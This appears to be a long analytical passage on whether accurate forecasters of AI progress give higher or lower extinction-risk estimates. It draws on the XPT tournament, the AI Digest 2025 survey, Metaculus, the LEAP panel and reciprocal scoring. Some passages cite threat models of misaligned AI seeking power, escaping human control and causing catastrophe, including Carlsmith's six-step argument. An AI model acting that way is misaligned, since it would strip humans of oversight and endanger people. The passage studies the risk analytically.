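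The researchers found no significant correlation between accuracy and risk estimates for any of the long-term risks they examined. The results for other risks support the AI finding less than independent results would, because people's answers about different risks were related. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the tournament's first results in 2023, it reported that risk estimates were highly correlated across topics, so people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for other dangers too. If chance hid a link between accuracy and worry about AI, it could easily have hidden similar links for nuclear war and pandemics.

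Another limitation is that participants gave their extinction estimates in 2022, before they knew how well they had forecast the next few years. The correlations therefore describe what accurate forecasters believed at the time. Some may have changed their minds since, particularly those who saw AI pass benchmarks years earlier than they expected. Finding out would require surveying the same people again.

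### Results on AI and climate technology

Overall, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields, and found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. The gap was not statistically significant, and is about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile. If two groups of equal size differ by that much, group membership explains less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

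The groups differed much more on the four AI questions. The next table gives the probability each group assigned to the result that occurred.

| AI question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual outcome at least twice as much probability as the superforecasters did on every question, but even they usually considered it unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on forecasting advanced AI, cites a similar result from an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress on MATH and other benchmarks.

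Suppose each group were a single forecaster with the probabilities in the table, and the XPT's four questions were independent. Multiplying the four probabilities would then give what happened a joint probability of 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. These results would favour the view that the experts understand AI progress better by about 65 to 1.

But these questions share causes, as AI benchmark questions generally do. If their correlation is 0.7, as assumed earlier, the four questions provide only as much evidence as about 1.3 independent ones, which reduces the strength of the evidence to roughly 4 to 1.

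The climate questions are another reason for caution. Both groups expected clean technology to advance much faster than it did, and the experts' median forecasts were further off.

| Climate question, for 2024 | Actual result | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes |

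For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood something about their field that the superforecasters missed. Or experts in general may tend to be optimistic about how fast their subject will advance, and AI may happen to be a field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate.

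The AI experts also gave higher estimates of extinction risk from AI than the superforecasters did. Karger and colleagues report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats in general, and especially about AI. Someone who thinks AI extinction is fairly likely can therefore argue that the people who better anticipated AI progress were also more worried, and that the superforecasters' good results on other subjects are irrelevant.

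But the speed of AI progress is only one part of the disagreement about extinction, and this argument compares group averages. If accuracy itself is associated with higher extinction estimates, the superforecasters who did best on the AI questions should have given higher estimates than other superforecasters. The averages cannot show whether they did.

### A link specific to AI could still exist

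The opposite errors on AI and climate technology also affect how the individual correlations should be interpreted. A person who expected fast progress everywhere would have scored better on the AI benchmarks and worse on hydrogen and carbon capture. These differences partly cancel in an overall score.

A simple formula shows what this does to a correlation. Divide the overall accuracy score into a part from the AI questions and a part from all the others, and assume that the two parts are unrelated. If v is the share of the variation in the overall score that comes from the AI questions, then

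overall correlation = √v × AI correlation + √(1 − v) × correlation for the other questions

Each correlation here is between accuracy and the extinction estimate. The square roots appear because v is a share of variance, while correlations depend on standard deviations.

Suppose first that accuracy on the other questions is unrelated to extinction estimates. If AI questions account for half the variation in the overall score, a correlation of 0.21 between AI accuracy and extinction estimates produces a correlation of only 0.15 between overall accuracy and those estimates. If AI questions account for a quarter, an AI correlation of 0.30 produces the same 0.15. Under the earlier assumption about how widely estimates vary, a correlation of 0.30 means that the most accurate quartile's median is almost six times the least accurate quartile's. The XPT's null result could therefore be consistent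 with a substantial link between AI accuracy and extinction estimates.

Accuracy on AI questions and accuracy on the other questions could also correlate with extinction estimates in opposite directions. Suppose that people who expect fast technological change give higher extinction estimates. Between 2022 and 2025, they would have scored well on AI and badly on climate technology. If AI accounted for half the variation, correlations of 0.25 for AI and −0.25 for the other questions would give an overall correlation of zero. These values are hypothetical, but they show that an overall correlation near zero is compatible with quite different results for AI.

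The correlation for the AI questions alone would be more relevant than the overall correlation, but neither the Forecasting Research Institute's summary nor its short announcement of the study gives that figure. The institute already has the individual forecasts needed to calculate it.

The experts did better on the four highlighted questions and gave higher extinction estimates, so a researcher would also have to check the correlation within each group. A correlation has to be stronger to reach significance in a smaller group. The threshold is about 0.21 among 88 superforecasters and about 0.37 among 29 AI experts.

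An AI-only score would be more relevant than the overall score but less precise. Luck would affect it more, since it would use fewer questions and their outcomes would share more causes. Suppose its reliability were 20%, meaning that only 20% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between people, and the reliability of the extinction estimates were 80%. If the measured correlation across all 169 participants were exactly zero, the true correlation could then be anywhere between about −0.38 and 0.38. With an accuracy score whose reliability was 40%, the range would be −0.27 to 0.27.

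A positive correlation between accuracy on AI questions alone and estimates of AI extinction risk could also be due to luck, since forecasters who expect fast progress would score well in a period when progress happened to be fast. Researchers would need questions from another period to confirm the correlation.

### What the questions resolving in 2030 will add

Many more of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, when the researchers can score the same people again on the forecasts they gave in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over longer periods, and whether those who do best over five to eight years have systematically different views of existential risk.

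Several of the AI questions are more about the economy than benchmark scores. They cover US spending on computer research and development, the share of US GDP from software and information services, and labour force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Another is about the date of the first publicly known advanced AI. Benchmark scores can rise quickly while the economy changes slowly, so these questions should help distinguish people who understand AI's effects from those who just expected rapid progress.

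Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on risks from advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the domain experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91). The result will therefore give little evidence about which group forecast better unless he affirms it. It also depends on one person's judgement, and he might define general intelligence differently from the forecasters.

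Outside AI, the 2030 questions cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, direct air capture, and the share of electricity from solar and wind power. If clean technology catches up by 2030 with the forecasts that looked too optimistic in 2024, some participants who scored poorly at first will look much better. That would suggest they misjudged the timing of progress more than its direction.

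Other questions concern pandemics and nuclear weapons. Both superforecasters and experts expected there to be about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. When the groups agree, the outcome can't show which group is more accurate, but it can still show whether individuals whose forecasts were far from the median were more or less accurate than the others.

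The XPT's question about AI extinction by 2030 will also be of little use for comparing most participants. Both groups' medians were so close to zero that the typical member of either will get a nearly perfect score if humanity survives. Only participants with unusually high estimates would score noticeably worse, and even for them the evidence would be modest. Survival would favour someone who said nearly zero over the superforecaster who initially said 21.9% by about 1.3 to 1.

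The additional questions should make individual accuracy scores more reliable, but the number of participants will stay the same. If the reliability of the accuracy scores rose from 40% to 60%, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 would rise from about 60% to 78%, again assuming that the extinction estimates have a reliability of 80%. If the observed correlation were still exactly zero, it would be consistent with true correlations between about −0.22 and 0.22. Researchers could therefore use the 2030 data to detect a moderate link that the current study missed, but they probably could not rule out a small one.

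Researchers could learn more by asking new AI questions and recruiting more people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with systematic records of each forecaster's accuracy. It says that knowing which kinds of forecaster best predict AI progress is important for deciding how much weight to give longer-range forecasts, but that using track records on long-range questions is still an open problem.

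## Evidence from AI forecasting surveys, platforms and expert panels

Since the XPT, several projects have collected forecasts about AI alone, so their accuracy scores don't depend on skill in other subjects. Two of them, AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 and the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel, also asked their participants about the risk of disaster. Neither appears to have published a comparison of participants' accuracy with their risk estimates.

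### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which makes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran the survey with AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of future AI development. The survey's 421 respondents answered between November 2024 and January 2025 and could skip any question. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the organisers promoted the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in their followers.

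The research organisation Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. About 73% of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents expected it by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

Three-quarters of respondents put the chance that the overall impact of such AI would be "extremely negative for humanity in the long run" above 10%. That outcome is broader than extinction, since a permanent dictatorship could count, and the question had no deadline. Someone could consistently answer 30% here and give 3% for extinction by 2100. Even so, the respondents were probably much more worried than the typical XPT participant, as one might expect from a survey that recruited volunteers through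 AI newsletters and social media.

Most of the survey's questions had clear numerical answers:

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Level shown to early respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
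| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The other four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats also rose, but the median respondent had given that only a 30% chance. Epoch AI attributes this miss mainly to respondents underestimating how much AI could help people without expert training. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category during the year,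 so the question about persuasion had no answer.

The organisers had to judge how to resolve the question on chemical and biological threats. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it tracked the risk, but the organisers counted it as a yes in the final results. Anyone who had given a very low probability therefore lost points on a question that might not have been scored. With only ten scored questions, one such decision can noticeably change a person's rank.

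Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of these ranges contained the result for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, so respondents were slightly underconfident, but only 58% did for revenue. These ranges could help separate people who knew they were guessing from people who were confidently wrong, but only 111 to 149 respondents per question gave a usable one.

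### Accuracy by timelines, and the missing comparison by risk

Epoch AI divided respondents by when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Those who expected it by 2030 did slightly worse on the five benchmark questions than those who expected it later, with mean scores of −0.014 and +0.059 (higher is better). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39) and was tiny compared with the range of scores on the survey's leaderboard, about −6 to 2.

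The survey result is consistent with the two groups being equally accurate or with the people with longer timelines having a modest advantage. A gap of 0.073 with p = 0.39 implies a standard error of about 0.085 and a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.24. If about 400 people were split evenly between the groups, that interval is −0.11 to 0.28 standard deviations.

The result also depends on what happened in 2025. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. If, for example, they typically forecast 50% on FrontierMath and the others forecast 30%, the actual score of 40.7% would make both groups wrong by about ten points. If the score had been 55%, the same forecasts would have been wrong by 5 and 25 points, and the group with short timelines would have looked more skilled. The comparison also leaves out revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast,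 so people who expected rapid growth had an advantage there.

AI Futures Project observes that the median respondent was about right on benchmarks and expected human-level AI in 2030, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that date. But respondents who expected it later forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would support later dates too. Respondents may have agreed about benchmark scores but disagreed about what the scores imply about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, and says a crucial difference between their timelines is how closely they think benchmark progress tracks progress towards human-level AI.

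In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the background questions would let them see who forecast best, including whether people with high or low risk estimates were more accurate. Their interim report charted each risk group's forecasts on every question. Those charts can show whether worried people expected faster progress, but not who was right, because most of the results weren't yet known. When the results came in, Epoch AI and AI Futures Project reported accuracy only by timelines, not by risk group.

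The result for timelines can't fill this gap, even though people who expect AI sooner may also tend to be more worried. If a is the correlation between early timelines and accuracy, and b is the correlation between early timelines and high risk estimates, the correlation between accuracy and risk estimates must lie within these limits:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The published scores imply that a is about −0.04, again assuming two equal groups and about 400 people. If b were 0.5, the correlation between accuracy and risk estimates could be anywhere from about −0.89 to 0.85. The near-zero relationship between timelines and accuracy is therefore very weak evidence about how accuracy relates to risk estimates. For example, someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 may see less danger than someone who expects it in 2060, because they think it will be easy to control.

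The organisers have most of what they need for the missing comparison. If all 421 respondents answered the relevant questions, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of about 0.14. With the reliabilities assumed earlier (0.4 for accuracy and 0.8 for risk estimates), this corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.24. In the XPT, the true correlation would have to be about 0.38 for the same chance of detection. The survey's advantage would be smaller in practice because few of its respondents think AI is safe, so their risk estimates vary less.

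AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It again covers subjects including benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. If enough of the same people took part, the results would show whether the top forecasters from the 2025 survey can do well again.

### People with strong forecasting records

Some of the 2025 survey's best forecasters are well known in the debate about AI risk. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting competitions, came 14th. Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, all members of AI Futures Project, came 10th, 16th and 41st. Kokotajlo answered before OpenAI announced o3, and came eighth among the 138 people who did so. Cotra also answered before the announcement, which makes her third place more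 impressive.

Kokotajlo, who is among the most pessimistic people in the field, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He and Larsen both helped write *AI 2027*, which has two endings, one of which has AI killing almost everyone. Their strong results show that people can worry a great deal about AI and still forecast its near-term progress well.

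But their public estimates are for different questions, so a researcher can't simply compare those estimates with the forecasters' ranks. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives a 0.5% chance that by the end of 2026 a population of AI systems will be operating beyond human control and able to resist even the US military. Her forecast covers only one year and an event that people might survive. A constant risk of 0.5% a year would add up to about 31% by 2100, so her low figure doesn't imply that she is unconcerned about the long run.

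Even if these five people had answered the same extinction question, their estimates would be weak evidence about whether accuracy correlates with risk estimates. Three-quarters of all respondents gave a risk above 10%, so five people picked at random would all do so about 24% of the time. With five people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Three of the five also work together and have probably influenced each other's views of near-term progress and long-run risk. The named forecasters are also an unusual sample, because AI Futures Project reported ranks only for staff who agreed to share their names. A fair comparison would also need estimates from the people who finished 300th and 400th.

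Forecasting teams with strong records on other subjects disagree just as much. In forecasts published in September 2022, Samotsvety, a team that has won forecasting competitions and includes several superforecasters, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe prevented the development of sufficiently advanced AI. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, asked superforecasters to assess an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Their median estimate of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 1%.

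Carlsmith's argument multiplies the probabilities of six steps, each assuming the ones before it. His original figures, from 2021, were:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI capable of planning and acting strategically in the world | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building an aligned version is much harder than building a misaligned one that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
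| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps multiply to about 5%, although he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Questions about AI benchmarks are mainly relevant to the first step, which is whether such AI will be feasible by 2070. If a forecaster's excellent record persuaded Carlsmith that this was certain, and his other figures stayed the same, the product would rise only to 8%. A forecaster who agreed with him about the speed of AI progress could still arrive at 1% or less by giving much lower probabilities for the middle steps.

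The gap between Samotsvety and Good Judgment arises partly because they answered different questions. Samotsvety's question had a later deadline and assumed no earlier catastrophe. Those differences seem too small to explain a 25-fold gap, so people with excellent general forecasting records evidently can disagree widely about AI. But these group figures don't show whether the members who forecast AI best were more worried than their teammates.

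### What Metaculus data allow

Metaculus hosted a copy of AI Digest's questions as the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, but only three to five people answered each one. Three people answered the risk question, and their combined forecast was 60%. The combined forecasts for revenue and all five benchmarks were below the actual results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 14% and the result was 40.7%.

This doesn't show that a group of very worried people underestimated AI progress. The people who answered the risk question may not be the same people who answered the others, and three people are far too few. Even if accuracy and worry were unrelated, ranking three people by accuracy would give the same order as ranking them by worry, or the exact reverse, a third of the time.

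Metaculus has the data to compare each person's record on AI questions with the same person's forecasts about long-run risk. Its ordinary question pages show the combined forecast and the number of forecasters, so outsiders can't use them to make this comparison. No one appears to have published it.

A researcher with access would still face the platform's 0.1% minimum for yes-or-no forecasts. The XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2050 was 0.03%, so on this platform more than half of them would have had to enter a higher number than they believed. Estimates of one in two thousand and one in a million would both be recorded as 0.1%. This would hide any relationship between accuracy and estimates among the least worried forecasters.

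People also have little reason to work hard on a question that won't resolve until 2100, and those who answered years ago may never have updated their forecasts. A fairer comparison would include only people who had forecast the extinction question recently and had answered enough AI questions to have a meaningful score. That could exclude most of a very large user base.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

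The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. It has many more AI experts than the XPT, and researchers can use it to track the same people's forecasts over time.

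The panel gave its first catastrophe estimates of 2026 in a survey between 19 May and 10 June. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median estimates for an AI catastrophe, defined as in the XPT. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

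| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the panel's first survey, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress is between the risks under the other two scenarios, the overall risk by 2100 would be roughly 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes medians with averages and combines surveys from different years. The range is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 and above the superforecasters' 2.13%.

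The experts' medians can also be used to estimate how much disagreement about the pace of AI progress affects risk estimates. If two people accept the figures for 2100, but one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it 80%, with slow progress the only alternative, their overall estimates would be 3.6% and 8.4%. Finding out which of them better predicts AI progress would help choose between those estimates, but disagreement about pace couldn't explain differences of a hundredfold or more. Some of those differences have other causes. For instance, some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

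On some questions, superforecasters on the panel are more worried about AI than the experts or expect faster progress. Their median probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 is 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. In an April and May survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030.

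The superforecasters and the experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. AGI here meant commercially available AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals on almost all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

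These are differences between groups. Murphy and colleagues came closest to an individual-level result when they checked whether carelessness or confusion explained why the public expected less AI progress than the experts. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly, and neither group systematically expected more progress. This suggests that general forecasting skill doesn't lead people to expect more or less AI progress, at least among the public. The check did not test accuracy on AI questions or compare estimates of catastrophe.

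The Forecasting Research Institute intends to identify the most accurate forecasters on its panel and see what else they believe. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Some panellists had expected much faster progress, and a quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030. The institute's 2026 reports on risk and timelines break down results by group but not by individual accuracy.

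A single result like this is a weak basis for identifying the best forecasters. A reader noted in a comment on the institute's post that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant five correct answers. One more or fewer correct answer would have changed the score by almost seven percentage points. Earlier models had each solved only one problem, but between them they had solved three different ones.

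Other LEAP questions are hard to score. The panel gave separate forecasts of US cybercrime losses in 2026 for slow and rapid AI progress to 2030, so researchers won't know which forecast to score until they know which scenario happened. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so panellists who had expected governments to act early got no credit for it.

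XPT participants gave their extinction estimates before they knew how accurate their forecasts had been. LEAP could eventually help with this weakness because it repeats questions. In spring 2026, its panel answered a question from its first survey again, about how important a technology AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expert's expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. If the institute asks about catastrophe again, it could see whether accurate AI forecasters changed their estimates differently from inaccurate ones.

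In total, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both surveys, close to the 270 needed to detect a true correlation of 0.30 under the reliabilities assumed earlier. A panel this size could therefore be large enough to detect a moderate correlation between accuracy and AI catastrophe estimates, if most members keep answering until enough varied questions resolve.

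## Forecasters who predict other forecasters well

In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts, a skill researchers call intersubjective accuracy, gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. Accuracy about events showed no link to these estimates. The pattern is weak evidence that the lower estimates are better, because it could also arise if participants simply assumed that other people thought as they did.

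### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasts on questions whose answers nobody will know for decades, or ever. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into two separate teams, and asking each person to predict the median of the other team's forecasts. Forecasts closer to that median earn larger prizes, which the organisers can pay as soon as the forecasts are in.

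Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may settle on a lazy answer. Suppose three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number for how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work. The researchers propose including at least one person whom the others know to be careful, so the others have to work out the careful answer to match it. This works only if everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer. In the XPT, months of work did not bring superforecasters and AI experts to the same answer.

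The paper also gives a simple model of what a forecaster should do. Each person receives a noisy signal, s, of the true value, θ, and chooses a forecast, f. Leaving out the cost of effort, the person wants to minimise

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²

Here m is the average of everyone else's forecasts, α is how much the person cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of two guesses:

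f = (α × best guess of θ + π × best guess of m) ÷ (α + π)

If everyone's signal is centred on the truth, both guesses equal s, so a forecaster does best by reporting s honestly. A rational forecaster in this model therefore predicts other people's views by assuming that they resemble her own.

The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 prizes for forecasts close to the outcomes, and a second group could win the same prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that the winners would be chosen at random. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. On another measure, which used each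 person's whole range of forecasts, the first group did slightly better than the second.

Paying people to predict superforecasters can produce forecasts about as good as paying them to predict events, at least over periods shorter than four weeks. But this result compares groups with different incentives, so it doesn't show that the individuals who are best at predicting other people are also the best at predicting events, which is what matters for interpreting the XPT.

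On some questions in the XPT, participants gave their own probability and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted others' forecasts.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another is attractive for questions about extinction because they can get their results within days. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues expected accuracy to fade more slowly over long horizons when people predict each other, because people are more careful when someone will check their answers soon. But they called such measures a "silver standard" and advised treating them warily until they had proved useful, for example by predicting objective outcomes. They also warned that two teams may agree only because they share the same misconceptions.

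### The difference in extinction estimates

The researchers ranked the superforecasters and the experts by intersubjective accuracy and divided each group into fifths. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives these estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth at predicting others | Ratio |
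|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% | 18 |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% | 29 |

Each fifth contains at most about 18 superforecasters or 16 experts, so a few unusual people could change these figures considerably. Still, the ratios are much larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups' median estimates of AI extinction risk.

The estimates in the table are for extinction from all causes, not AI alone. The Forecasting Research Institute says that people with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction "from all sources", but its announcement doesn't give separate figures for AI. AI probably accounts for much of the difference, because most participants considered it the largest single risk. A reader's comment on the announcement quotes superforecasters' medians of 0.074% for extinction from nuclear war and 0.01% for extinction from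 engineered pathogens, compared with 0.38% for AI. An expert who gave a total of 32% probably also gave a high estimate for AI.

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most convinced of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. These participants, whose own estimates were high, would therefore have had poor intersubjective scores on AI.

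### Clancy's case for the lower estimates

Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether speeding up science is worth the added risk of engineered pandemics. The answer depends heavily on whether the superforecasters or the experts are right about extinction. He gave the superforecasters about a three in four chance of being right, and cited intersubjective accuracy as one of his three reasons.

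He argues that people who can predict what others will say "plausibly best understand their opponents' arguments". Someone who understands both sides and still gives a low estimate has presumably considered the case for a high one and found it unconvincing. People who misjudge their opponents may never have properly considered the opposing case.

The experts who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave an estimate of 1.1%, close to the superforecasters' overall median of 1% and far below the domain experts' median of 6%. The superforecasters who were worst at predicting others gave 7%, close to the typical domain expert's estimate. In both groups, participants who understood others better seem to have given estimates closer to the typical superforecaster's.

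The argument requires two uncertain inferences. The first is that someone who accurately predicts another person's number understands that person's reasons. But a participant could learn the number by reading the forum or remembering an earlier survey. The tournament's last stage showed participants other groups' forecasts, so any predictions made after that would partly measure who had paid attention to those forecasts.

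The other inference is that understanding everyone's reasons makes a person's own estimate more accurate. That could fail if the whole tournament misjudged something. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, for example, both groups gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning gold, and an AI did win it. Anyone who predicted the groups' forecasts exactly would have had perfect intersubjective accuracy on the question. A participant who said 40% and assumed that others agreed would have had very poor intersubjective accuracy, but their own forecast would have been much more accurate.

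### How projection could produce the same pattern

People often project, assuming that others think as they do. Suppose nine forecasters have different estimates of extinction risk, with a median of 1%, and each gives their own estimate when asked to predict the group's median. None of them has any insight into the others' views.

| Own estimate, also used as the prediction | Error in percentage points | Error as a ratio |
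|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.97 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.25% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1% | 0 | 1 |
| 2% | 1 | 2 |
| 4% | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 29 | 30 |

If the organisers measure errors in percentage points, the three best predictors estimate the risk at 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%, and the three worst at 4%, 10% and 30%. The medians are 0.5% and 10%, a 20-fold difference. This closely resembles the XPT's result for superforecasters, even though all the forecasters in the example understand each other equally well.

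The results depend heavily on measuring errors in percentage points. When the true median is 1%, a guess can be at most one point too low but up to 99 points too high. Measuring errors as ratios removes most of this asymmetry. With ratios, the three best predictors have estimates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the worst four come from both ends of the table. Even with ratios, projection would favour low estimates if more people were far above the median than far below it.

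Projection doesn't fit the real figures perfectly. If people projected and the score measured ratios, the best predictors should have given estimates near the medians they were predicting. But the best superforecasters gave 0.4% when their group's median was 1%, and the best experts gave 1.1% when the domain experts' median was 6%. Measuring errors in percentage points could explain some of this, as it does in the example, because the experts also predicted the superforecasters' estimates. An expert who projected an estimate of 1.1% would have been almost exactly right about the superforecasters and about five points too low about the experts. An expert who projected 32% would have been too high by 31 points about the superforecasters and 26 points about the experts.

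Scores that combined several questions would favour low estimates even more. The medians for 2030 were tiny, so someone who gave very low probabilities throughout could assume that others did the same and be nearly right each time. Insight into other forecasters' views may also have contributed, but the quintile figures can't show how much.

In the model behind reciprocal scoring, being close to the median is a sign of accuracy because everyone's signal is centred on the truth. But when two groups' medians are far apart, at least one group's signals aren't centred on the truth, so the model doesn't support Clancy's argument here. And if projection explains the result, the best predictors are mostly people whose views were already near the middle, so their estimates add little to what we can learn about the risk from the medians.

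### Careless answers and small probabilities

Some high estimates may come from careless participants. If one participant in ten picked numbers at random between 0% and 100%, most of those participants would end up in the worst fifth and make up nearly half of it. Their extinction estimates would average 50%. Careless low answers would be much harder to notice, because someone who entered zero for every risk would be off by only a few points and could look insightful.

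Fatigue was a problem in the tournament. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and gradually losing motivation. Another commenter gave dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The higher dropout rate among experts might help explain why the difference between the best and worst fifths was larger in that group, although experts may also have disagreed more about the risk.

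Some participants may have tried hard but had trouble with small probabilities. According to a comment on the same announcement, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format had probably affected tournament participants less. Anyone who struggled with small percentages would tend to overestimate both the risk and other people's estimates of it. This explanation favours Clancy more than projection does, because it would be a good reason to trust those people's high estimates less.

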